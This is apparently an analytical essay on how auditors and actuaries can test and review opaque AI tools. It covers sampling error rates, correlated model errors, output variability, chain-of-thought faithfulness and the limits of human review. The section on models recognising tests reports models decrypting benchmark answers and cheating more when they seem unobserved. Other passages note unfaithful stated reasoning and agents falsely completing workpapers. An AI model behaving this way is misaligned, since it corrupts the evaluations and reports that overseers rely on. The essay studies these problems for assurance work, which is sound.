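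A universal pass mark probably wouldn't work. A tool that misses 15% of important points in board minutes may still be useful if the auditor reads all the minutes anyway, but the same miss rate could be unacceptable in a tool used to choose which contracts go unread. The second firm's decision might be reasonable if it also does far more of its own testing on revenue. Auditing standards don't set a number for sufficient appropriate evidence in other kinds of audit work either.

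Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of RSM UK, who belonged to the working group behind the FRC's guidance, says in ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC’s guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) that no firm can guarantee a tool will always produce exactly the right output, because there are too many possible inputs.

Still, the criticism is largely right. Professional judgement works best when people find out whether their past judgements were correct, but the FRC's review found that none of the six largest firms formally measured how automated tools affected audit quality. In the contract example, the firm relies on extensive experience of how much assurance different procedures provide, and firms have much less such experience with language models.

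Without setting a single pass mark, the FRC could require each firm to record how often a tool failed in tests, what failure rate the firm would accept for that use, and which other audit work justified that rate. An inspector could then ask the second firm to explain its 15%. In its 2025 guidance, the FRC already expects firms to document the criteria they use to measure the performance of tools they build. But it doesn't ask for an acceptable failure rate, and it expects less information about the development of tools that firms buy.

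That gap particularly affects small audit firms. Ian Pay of ICAEW, a UK accountancy body, points out that the FRC's 2026 guidance assumes teams of specialists that small firms don't have. These firms rely heavily on outside providers for their technology and audit methods. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, adds that most AI tools in audits are features of existing products. He wanted more advice on what to ask vendors.

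Clark also complained that the guidance devotes only one paragraph to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The FRC actually mentions it in several places, including its advice on human review, but gives little detail on preventing it. A small firm that can't test a tool thoroughly will depend even more on its auditors to notice when the tool is wrong.

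## Which tests can support reliance on an AI system that cannot be inspected?

Professional bodies set no pass mark for AI tools, but anyone can calculate how much reliance a test result supports. Suppose an insurer has a vendor's language model read 100,000 claim files a year and record whether each claimant has hired a lawyer. Claims with lawyers cost $30,000 more on average, so the insurer's actuary uses the model's answers to set reserves, although nobody can fully explain how the model reaches them.

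The actuary can still use most of the checks that ASOP No. 56 lists, such as comparing the output with actual results or with another model. But several of these checks provide weaker evidence about a language model than about an ordinary formula.

### Testing against known answers

The actuary asks experienced claims staff to read a random sample of files and compares their answers with the model's. The Actuarial Standards Board accepts this type of comparison but doesn't specify a sample size.

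If the model gets a share p of all files wrong, the chance that it gets n random files right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5%:

0.95⁵⁸ = 5.1%

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

If an actuary tests a model on 59 files and finds no mistakes, the actuary can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%, because a model with an error rate of 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of getting all 59 right. To support a rate below 1%, the actuary needs 299 files without a mistake, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. The number of files needed is roughly three divided by the error rate, so a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

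An error rate of 1% over 100,000 files means 1,000 mistakes. If every mistake were a missed lawyer, the reserves would be $30 million too low. If in half of them the model instead reported a lawyer where there was none, the errors would cancel out in the total.

The overall error rate can also hide a weakness in one group of files. Suppose only 5,000 of the claimants have lawyers. A model that missed 1,000 of them, or one in five, would still have an overall error rate of 1%. A random sample of 299 files would include only about 15 with lawyers. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 5%, the actuary needs 59 such files, and would have to read about 1,180 random files to find them.

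If the model makes one mistake in the test, the actuary needs 473 files instead of 299 to support an error rate below 1%. The actuary should choose the number of files in advance, because someone who keeps adding more until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad model. If the insurer rewrites its instructions to the model after a failed test, the next test needs new files.

When the true answer is not yet known, as with the final cost of an open claim, the actuary can test the system on simulated data with a known answer. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave four AI agents simulated investment returns and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average. In the 110 datasets with nothing to predict, the agents reported that they could beat the average 16% to 44% of the time, while a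 conventional statistical test found a pattern in 8%.

Liu then told three of the agents to report success only if the evidence met a 5% significance level. Their false alarm rates fell to between 0% and 3%, but they also missed more real patterns. In datasets that contained a weak pattern, GPT-6.1 Sol's detection rate fell from 59% to 6%. Counting only false alarms would have made the instruction look very successful.

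### When a clean result misleads

The sampling calculation assumes that the test files are typical of the files the model will read. Suppose 10% of the insurer's files contain handwritten letters, but the actuary tests only typed files. If the model makes mistakes on 0.1% of typed files and 20% of handwritten ones, it has about a three in four chance of making none on 299 typed test files. It would then make about 2,090 mistakes a year, more than twice the limit the test seemed to support.

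Published test questions can mislead because a model may have access to the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a public test of web research and decrypted its answers. An actuary who tests a model on well-known market data may also be testing its memory, since Liu found that Claude Opus 5.5 could recall some past investment returns without looking them up. An insurer's private claim files are safer because the model is less likely to have seen them.

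The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose the 299 files use only 59 different forms, and the model gets either all or none of the files on a given form right. The actuary then has only 59 independent tests, which support an error rate below 5% rather than below 1%.

A vendor can also change the model after the test. Liu notes that OpenAI supplied two of the tested models only under undated names, so the model behind a name could change. Liu therefore reran the original instructions alongside the new ones instead of comparing the new results with old runs.

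An insurer can do something similar by keeping its test files and the model's answers. If an update changes 2% of answers, the chance of seeing at least one change in 299 files is 99.8%. Staff need to read only the files where the answers differ, although comparing answers won't reveal mistakes that both versions make.

### Comparing two models

The actuary might also check the vendor's model against one from another company. The FRC suggests that audit firms can use one language model to review another's output, or run the same task on several, because models differ in their capabilities and biases.

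Suppose each model gets 5% of the files wrong, and the actuary accepts every answer on which the models agree. The number of wrong answers the actuary accepts depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

| Out of 100,000 files | Independent mistakes | Half of each model's mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90,250 | 92,500 |
| Only one right, so they disagree | 9,500 | 5,000 |
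| Both wrong, so they agree | 250 | 2,500 |

If the models share half their mistakes, comparing their outputs leaves ten times as many errors undetected. The models also agree more often, so the comparison looks more reassuring even though it provides weaker evidence.

Language models share mistakes partly because vendors train them on much of the same text. If many websites describe a legal rule incorrectly, models from several companies may learn the same error. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they were from different companies.

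Errors in the answer key might explain some of this. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used set, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites an error rate of about 6.7% in MMLU's answers. If the key is wrong and two models are right, they will appear to share a mistake, and this will happen most often with accurate models.

Forecasts avoid this problem because they can be checked against what happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters face the same surprises, but the correlation between their errors is typically only 0.1 to 0.3.

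Adding more models may not help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

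The actuary also shouldn't use a second model to supply the "known" answers for a test. Kim and colleagues found that a model overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct.

As with catastrophe models, disagreements are more useful than agreements. In the right-hand column of the table, staff who read the 5,000 disputed files would find 2,500 of the vendor model's 5,000 mistakes. The actuary might find more mistakes with a different kind of method, such as searching the files for law firms' names, because that method would probably share fewer of the model's mistakes.

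### Variation between identical runs

Changing an input to see how the output changes works best when the same input always produces the same output, but language models often give different answers to the same input.

Some of the variation is deliberate, because language models usually generate words partly at random. Users can often reduce this with a setting called temperature. But *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that repeated data analyses could differ even at a temperature of zero. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, gives several technical reasons. Computers can round numbers differently when doing many calculations in parallel, and a vendor may send identical requests to different hardware. One changed word can then alter everything after it. The researchers also couldn't set the temperature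 to zero for Claude Opus 4.8, because the service they used rejected the setting.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on research and customer service tasks, running each model five times per task. They scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36. Consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

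In Liu's experiment, two runs on the same data reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on which of the three commercial models Liu used. But some tasks are much more stable. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) had a model make three financial forecasts from each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variation came from differences between the responses, not between repeated runs. An actuary therefore has to measure the variation for the task at hand.

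Suppose the insurer also has the model estimate the final cost of claims. The actuary adds $10,000 to the medical bills in one file and wants to know how much the estimate rises. If estimates for an unchanged file have a standard deviation of $10,000, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about $14,000, which could easily hide the effect. With 50 runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages is:

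$10,000 × √(2 ÷ 50) = $2,000

The actuary can now tell whether the estimate responds to the bills. An actuary who reconciles this year's output with last year's faces the same problem, because some differences may have no identifiable cause.

### Changes in wording

Averaging many runs of one request doesn't remove the effect of its wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) gave models two similar requests to choose 20 genes from the same data. For some models the two lists had little in common, even though each request gave very stable results when repeated.

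A single sentence in the instructions can strongly affect what an AI agent concludes. Liu gave three agents the same 160 sets of simulated returns under different instructions. One version added a sentence saying that earlier research had found a real pattern, and another said that forecasting was very unlikely to work. The table shows how often each agent concluded that it could beat the historical average.

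| Agent | Discouraging sentence | No added sentence | Encouraging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

Some movement is reasonable, since a human analyst should also consider earlier research. But Liu's sentences gave no details of that research, and the encouraging sentence also increased false alarms. A manager whose request mentions a hope for good results might well get them.

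Some tasks are less sensitive to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about decisions and found no statistically reliable change in the measured behaviour of four models. Rabanser and colleagues found that some models handled rewording much better than others.

The insurer can deal with much of this by settling the wording before the test and keeping it afterwards. The wording inside the claim files is harder to control. The actuary could take files with known answers, rewrite a lawyer's letter in several ways, and check whether the model still finds the lawyer.

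### Does the stated reasoning explain the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before answering. The FRC suggests that an audit tool could include this "chain of thought" to help auditors interpret its output. The chain of thought would also be a great help to an actuary if it showed what actually led to the answer.

To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers add a hint to the question. Young asked 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and that the model itself had chosen it before. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the answer in the hint. Young then used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

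It did so in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. The model might similarly follow a manager's opinion in a claim file without mentioning it.

These percentages depend on how researchers run the test. A different method of classifying the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, but only 39% of the time in an earlier experiment that Young cites. Young's hints were more explicit, and the vendor may have updated the model. In the earlier experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time.

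Users who see only the final answer may learn much less. A rougher keyword analysis found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that the rest of its reasoning is false. The reasoning may be incomplete but still describe some of the steps that led to the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that written reasoning tends to be accurate when a model needs it to do the task. A long calculation is a likely example, and an actuary can check the arithmetic directly.

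But even sensible reasoning can be misleading about how a model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a model that added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for similar sums. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. They also describe models that make a mistake in one step and use the correct figure later without saying so. They argue that people should verify a model's stated reasoning before relying on it as an explanation.

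For the insurer, the reasoning is most useful when it refers to something staff can check. If the reasoning cites a law firm's letter of 3 March stating that the firm represents the claimant, staff can open the letter. The letter supports the answer whether or not it influenced the model. But the actuary can't conclude that the manager's opinion had no effect because the reasoning doesn't mention it. To find out, the actuary has to remove the opinion and run the file again, preferably many times.

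### What can interpretability methods add?

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model from its internal activity, with some success. The finding about 36 and 59 came from this kind of analysis. Barez and colleagues think some shortcuts like this one are detectable only with access to a model's internals.

The results are less encouraging on whether the tools help someone predict what a model will do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary conversations with language models, then asked an AI agent to predict whether a particular change to the user's request would change the behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three interpretability tools than with the conversation alone. These tools had previously helped to uncover behaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into models, but the tools'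 reports almost never contained causal claims.

Changing the request and running the model again was more informative. In one example, a model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to neutral names, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 runs. This strongly suggests that the original names had misled it. A complete investigation of one behaviour cost about $1 to $2.

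An actuary who uses a vendor's model can do this kind of experiment, but usually can't use the interpretability tools, which require access to the model's internal activity. Even with that access, the actuary would need to test the tools' explanations by changing the inputs.

### When a model recognises a test

Many models can tell tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave transcripts of both to 12 models. In a random pair with one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

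An AI system can behave differently in tests than in real use, which can make test results too optimistic or too pessimistic. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small, tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence said the task was part of a benchmark. By contrast, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did.

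These experiments mostly concern safety and cheating, so they may be weak evidence of whether a model can find a lawyer's name in a claim file. But an actuary who suspects a problem can't simply add a margin for it, because the error could be in either direction.

The insurer can avoid most of this problem by testing the model on its ordinary work. Each month, staff could choose files at random after the model has answered, so nothing distinguishes them from the rest. This doesn't help the insurer decide whether to start using the model. For that, the insurer could first run the model alongside the existing process without relying on its answers.

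### What each check can support

| Check | What it can support | What defeats it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | A limit on the error rate for similar cases | Untypical or leaked cases, clustered mistakes, later updates | Running the model, and reliable answers |
| Invented data | How often the model finds false patterns or misses real ones | Real data that differ from the invented data | Running the model |
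| Random samples of live work | The error rate in actual use | Updates after the sample, or outcomes that take years to learn | Records of the model's inputs and answers |
| Rerunning old cases | Whether an update changed the answers | Mistakes that both versions make | The old answers and the new version |
| Another model | Which cases to examine first | Shared mistakes | A second model |
| Repeated runs | How much answers vary by chance | Mistakes that occur in every run | Running the model many times |
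| Changed inputs or wording | Whether a particular factor affects the answer | Too few runs, or changes that nobody tried | Running the model on altered cases |
| Stated reasoning | Facts and calculations to check | Influences that the model doesn't mention | The full reasoning, not just the answer |
| Interpretability tools | Clues about hidden shortcuts | Explanations that don't predict behaviour | The model's internal activity |

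## Does human review catch a model's errors?

Guidance on AI tools usually relies on a qualified person to review the output. For example, *Artificial Intelligence and Trust in the Chartered Accountancy Profession*, a paper from Chartered Accountants Worldwide, a network of accountancy bodies, asks firms whether they document their reviews and whether anyone has independently checked references and facts. Reviewers catch some errors, but in experiments professionals often accept wrong answers from AI and sometimes dismiss right ones.

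### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review a system that penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. According to CFO Dive, the contract was worth about A$440,000. Deloitte called the work an independent assurance review, although it was not an audit of financial statements.

Just before Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, its team used language models to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte (2025) told Australia's Department of Finance in a letter that it had trained the team to check AI output against sources. The team's review corrected some errors but missed others.

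Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found some of the errors in Deloitte's report in August. A newspaper then asked Deloitte about four academic works that appeared to be incorrect, including two books attributed to the same author. Deloitte checked the report again and found more errors. The corrected version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), and Deloitte refunded over A$97,000, about 22% of the original contract value.

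In an October letter apologising to the department, Deloitte's chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). This is hard to reconcile with the earlier letter, which described a review that followed the firm's training and policies. The department's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (DEWR, 2025), records that a new version with further corrections replaced the corrected report in February 2026.

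The reviewers could have caught the invented works without understanding language models. The team had given the model a complete list of sources, so a reviewer only had to compare the finished references with that list.

### Cases in 2026

Other large firms have had similar problems. In June, Umesh (2026) reported in *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed* that KPMG had withdrawn a global report on AI because several case studies were inaccurate and apparently invented by AI. Umesh (2026) also reported, in *PwC AI reports tainted by hallucination errors*, that in July the Financial Times found fabricated citations and misattributed material in PwC reports on AI and electric vehicles.

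These were published reports. Public cases involving signed audit or actuarial opinions are much harder to find, but that may be more because outsiders can't see an audit file or a reserve calculation than because errors are less common. Anyone can search for a cited book and find that it doesn't exist. *1 in 4 Execs Admit Financial Reporting AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey in which a quarter of executives admitted that AI errors in financial reporting had reached people outside the company.

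Errors in an audit file may also be less obvious than an invented book. For *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), auditors compared workpapers completed by AI agents with those completed by auditors. The agents repeatedly filled in items they should have left open. For example, when agents had no information for a test of events after the year end, some documented work on transactions from the year itself instead of noting that they couldn't do the test. A reviewer who only checks that every box is filled in would pass this workpaper.

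### Too much trust

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether 1,339 Greek teachers would correct an obviously wrong mark. The researchers showed each teacher a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and attributed the mark at random to a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

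For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too low. When they thought a colleague had given the 5, their own marks were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair one. The AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. For the other teachers the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too generous. Their average gap was larger, at 1.8 to 1.9 points, but the label made no statistically significant difference.

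The AI label made review worse in one situation, but most of the problem was there without it. Teachers stayed too close to the mark they were given, whoever they were told had given it. The label's effect appeared stronger among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. A firm probably shouldn't assume that its keenest users of AI are its best reviewers.

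An auditor who could lose their licence might be more careful than the teachers, who had little at stake. But a medical experiment produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

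| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would use a product that was wrong 30% of the time. Still, people come to trust a good AI tool in the same way, after a long run of correct answers before a wrong one.

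Giving reviewers an explanation of the AI's answer may not help them catch its errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of research on medical AI, cites evidence that explanations don't consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in wrong advice. It also cites evidence that people defer more to AI as its answers become harder to check.

### Too little trust

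Auditors may also discount an AI system that is right. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to a company's figures when the evidence against those figures came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist.

A working version of *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* describes how 170 audit seniors from the Big Four firms assessed a fictional bank's allowance for bad loans. They all saw the same evidence from their own firm, which suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some believed the evidence came from human specialists, and others believed it came from an AI system. The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property securing its loans. The table shows the average correction the auditors proposed.

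| How the bank valued the property | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform method using market data | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| The judgement of its loan officers | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank used a uniform method, auditors proposed a correction 43% smaller if the evidence came from the AI system. Managers had used only the two most favourable of three property price indices in that method, though it looked objective. When the bank relied on its loan officers instead, the source of the evidence made no statistically significant difference.

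This result is not especially robust. The researchers excluded 29 people who had misread the case, and with all of them included, the difference between the two rows was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, a share that would be unusually low now.

Later experiments suggest that the discounting depends as much on the auditor as on the evidence. In *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026) had experienced auditors assess an aggressive assumption in a company's valuation. A specialist advised in every version of the case that the assumption was aggressive, but relied heavily on AI in some versions and less in others. Before the task, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skills, which often included digital skills, while others wrote about their strongest.

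*Study: How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) reports experiments that auditors from firms in the Netherlands completed on paper. Auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave less weight to a specialist's advice when it relied heavily on AI, and thought the specialist less competent. Those who had written about their strongest skills did not discount the advice. In a second experiment, they gave AI-reliant advice more weight than a neutral group who had written about their commute.

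People may also give less weight to an AI system's good track record than to a person's. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that high but imperfect accuracy did less to increase people's reliance on an algorithm than on a human adviser, especially in financial reporting decisions.

These findings seem to conflict with the ones on too much trust, but both may arise because auditors favor output that lets them avoid an argument with the client. In both audit experiments, the auditors who discounted the AI were siding with the client. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors who thought their software was sophisticated leaned towards the conclusion the client preferred. An audit firm could check its records for this pattern by comparing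 how often its staff override AI output that supports the client's figures with how often they override output that contradicts them.

### What makes review effective?

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to estimate the final cost of open claims, and claims managers review its estimates.

A manager who reads the file and writes down $60,000 before seeing the model's estimate of $90,000 has to find out why they differ. If the manager sees the $90,000 first, $85,000 may start to look reasonable. The teachers' marks suggest this danger is real, though Goulas and colleagues did not test whether making an estimate first would help. Comparing managers' estimates before and after they see the model's would also show how far the model influences them. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used this design with 372 Danish doctors. Estimating first takes almost as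 long as doing the work without the model, so the insurer would probably do it only for a sample.

**Access to sources.** *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested reviews of AI drafts that contained wrong figures. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. The reviewers seem to have been language models, so the results may not apply to people. But the Deloitte case also suggests that reviewers need to check sources, because rereading a polished list of references doesn't show whether the books exist.

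**Enough time.** Reviewers in the same experiment checked much less when they trusted the drafts. When the researchers told them that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true figure was 30%, 29 of 40 reviews looked nothing up. When they knew the true figure, all 40 looked something up. Misplaced trust saved 21 minutes per draft, but it let through an extra 0.225 errors per draft. The researchers assumed that each would take 600 minutes to put right:

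0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes

A firm that tells its staff a tool is 97% accurate should be sure that the figure holds for the work they are reviewing.

Time also limits how much anyone can review. If the insurer has 100,000 claims and 1,000 hours for review, its managers can spend 36 seconds on every file or six minutes on each of 10,000 files. Thirty-six seconds is hardly enough to open a file, so the second option is probably better, especially if they choose some of the files at random.

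**Seeded errors.** The insurer can find out how good its reviewers are by adding known mistakes to the model's output. Suppose it adds 40, and the managers find 30 of them, along with 60 real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as the added ones, the managers have found 75% of them, so the total is about:

60 ÷ 0.75 = 80

About 20 real errors remain. However, *Counting the Bandages* cites research showing that seeded errors can make reviewers look better than they are. If the managers actually find only half of the real errors, 60 remain instead of 20. The best seeded errors are therefore copies of mistakes the model has made. The insurer also has to remove the seeded errors before anyone uses the estimates.

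*DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested whether an AI audit agent would help machine-learning researchers find errors in an AI-written paper that contained 36 planted ones. The researchers had an hour to look.

Reviewers who record specific reasons for agreeing with a model give a second reviewer something to check. "Agreed: the surgeon's letter of 3 March estimates $70,000 for the operation" does this, while "Reviewed and agreed" shows only that someone approved the output. There is less direct evidence for this measure than for access to sources. The closest may be the experiment on sophisticated software, where the bias towards the client disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors were missing signs of misstatement. This suggests that reviewers work harder when they expect someone to question their agreement. But a reviewer could ask a language model to write the reasons, so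 a supervisor would have to check some of them against the file.

### When the model is better than its reviewer

Human review may add little if the model is already better at the task, which could be true of some audit work. KPMG said the AI in its pilot audit of a large UK company asked better questions than its own accountants about aspects of the company's finances, though people still had to intervene, according to The Irish Times' *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness* (2026).

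Doctors have often failed to benefit from a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, against 74% for those without one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. However, the doctors with the model consulted it as they worked rather than reviewing a finished answer.

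In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. An earlier version of the paper concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI help.

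Human review can add more errors than it removes. If a reviewer corrects 60% of a model's errors but also changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones, this happens when the model's error rate is below about 4.8%.

| Out of 1,000 answers | Weaker model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 29 | 30 |
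| Errors after review | 49 | 34 |

The reviewer barely improves the weaker model's answers and more than triples the number of errors in the better model's. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better model produces fewer errors to fix and more right answers that the reviewer might wrongly change.

The usual reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than producing it, so a reviewer doesn't have to be better than the model at the task. Reviewers who can check an answer against a source will rarely change a right answer to a wrong one. A reviewer who still catches only 60% of errors but introduces none would leave 20 of the weaker model's 50 errors and 4 of the better model's 10.

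This reply works well for citations, facts taken from a document, and calculations that a reviewer can repeat. It works badly for omissions, because the reviewer has to read the contract to discover that a summary left out an important clause, and reading the contract is most of the work the model was supposed to save. It also fails for forecasts, such as the final cost of an open claim, because there is nothing to look up yet. The reviewer can only replace the model's judgement with their own, and the calculation in the table applies.

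For forecasts, reviewers may be most useful when they have information the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues found that extra information about the patient improved radiologists' performance. Similarly, a claims manager who knows that the insurer has just started settling claims faster can adjust the model's estimates for that reason without reconsidering each one.

Many tasks contain both kinds of work. In the experiment with the fictional bank, an auditor couldn't look up what the properties were worth, but could check which price indices the bank had used and see that it had left out the least favourable one.

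## Can a professional attest to a conclusion drawn from, or about, an opaque AI system?

A professional might attest to a conclusion drawn from an AI system or to a conclusion about the system itself. For example, an actuary could give an opinion on an insurer's reserves after an AI system helped to estimate them, and an accountant could confirm that a system scored as well on a test as its developer claims. The actuary can often sign without seeing inside the system, because the opinion concerns the reserves and there may be other evidence about them. Whether the accountant can sign depends mostly on what the developer claims.

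### An AI agent estimates a claims reserve

Suppose an insurer has sold car insurance for decades. Two years ago it also began covering companies that install home batteries, where installation mistakes might cause fires many years later. At the end of 2026 its managers ask an AI agent to estimate what the insurer still owes on claims. The agent reads the claims database, chooses its methods, writes its own code and produces a report estimating $59 million for car claims and $40 million for battery claims. The insurer's actuary has to give an opinion on the total, and both the actuary and the auditor would treat an error of $5 million as material.

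The agent is a model under ASOP No. 56, and nothing in that standard forbids the actuary from relying on it. But although the agent does the work of a junior actuary, it has no professional standing, so a well-written report from it doesn't replace checks on its output.

What must the actuary check? For car claims, the insurer's payment records provide most of the evidence (all amounts are invented).

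| Year of accident | Paid by the end of that year | Paid by a year later | Paid by two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $80 million | $120 million | $126 million |
| 2025 | $84 million | $126 million | |
| 2026 | $90 million | | |

Actuaries often use the chain-ladder method, which assumes that each year's claims will grow as earlier years' claims did. Here total payments grew by 50% in the second year and 5% in the third, and the insurer pays almost nothing after that. The remaining payments are:

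2025 accidents: $126 million × 0.05 = $6.3 million

2026 accidents: $90 million × (1.5 × 1.05 − 1) = $51.8 million

The total is about $58 million, and the agent's figure is only $1 million higher. The actuary could also give the agent the data as they stood at the end of 2023 and compare its estimate with what the insurer later paid.

How the agent works hardly matters at this point, because the opinion on car claims rests on the payment records and the actuary's own calculation. The $59 million figure is reasonable even if the agent reached it by a bad method and some luck.

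The two estimates must be independent. An agent that can edit the database might have deleted valid payments as duplicates, which would make both estimates too low. The actuary should therefore use a copy of the records that the agent couldn't change, and reconcile it to the insurer's bank payments.

### When opacity leaves a scope limitation

The battery business has two years of history and has paid almost no claims. The actuary can check the agent's $40 million reserve by multiplying the $50 million of premiums by the share that insurers have paid out on similar cover. If that share ranges from 50% to 110%, the reserve should be between $25 million and $55 million. The agent's figure is in the middle of that range, but $27 million or $53 million would also have passed the check.

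An auditor can still give an opinion when the range is wide. Future battery fires are uncertain no matter who estimates them, and an insurer can record a reasonable estimate and explain the uncertainty. If a person had chosen $40 million, the auditor could ask why they expected claims to be 80% of premiums and what evidence they had. The agent's report may also give reasons, but a language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

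There is often a way around this. Suppose the report says that cover for solar installers has cost 64% of premiums, and that battery installations should cost about a quarter more:

64% × 1.25 × $50 million = $40 million

The actuary can check the 64% against industry data and ask a fire engineer about the extra quarter. If the argument holds up, the actuary can adopt it. The opinion then rests on the argument, whether or not the agent really followed it.

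The problem remains if nobody can rebuild the figure. For example, the agent may have read 3,000 installation reports and adjusted its estimate for each one, and no engineer can tell whether the adjustments make sense. The auditor then has no useful outcomes, no precise independent estimate and no process to test. This is a scope limitation caused by the agent's opacity, since the auditor might have accepted a documented method with the same range of uncertainty.

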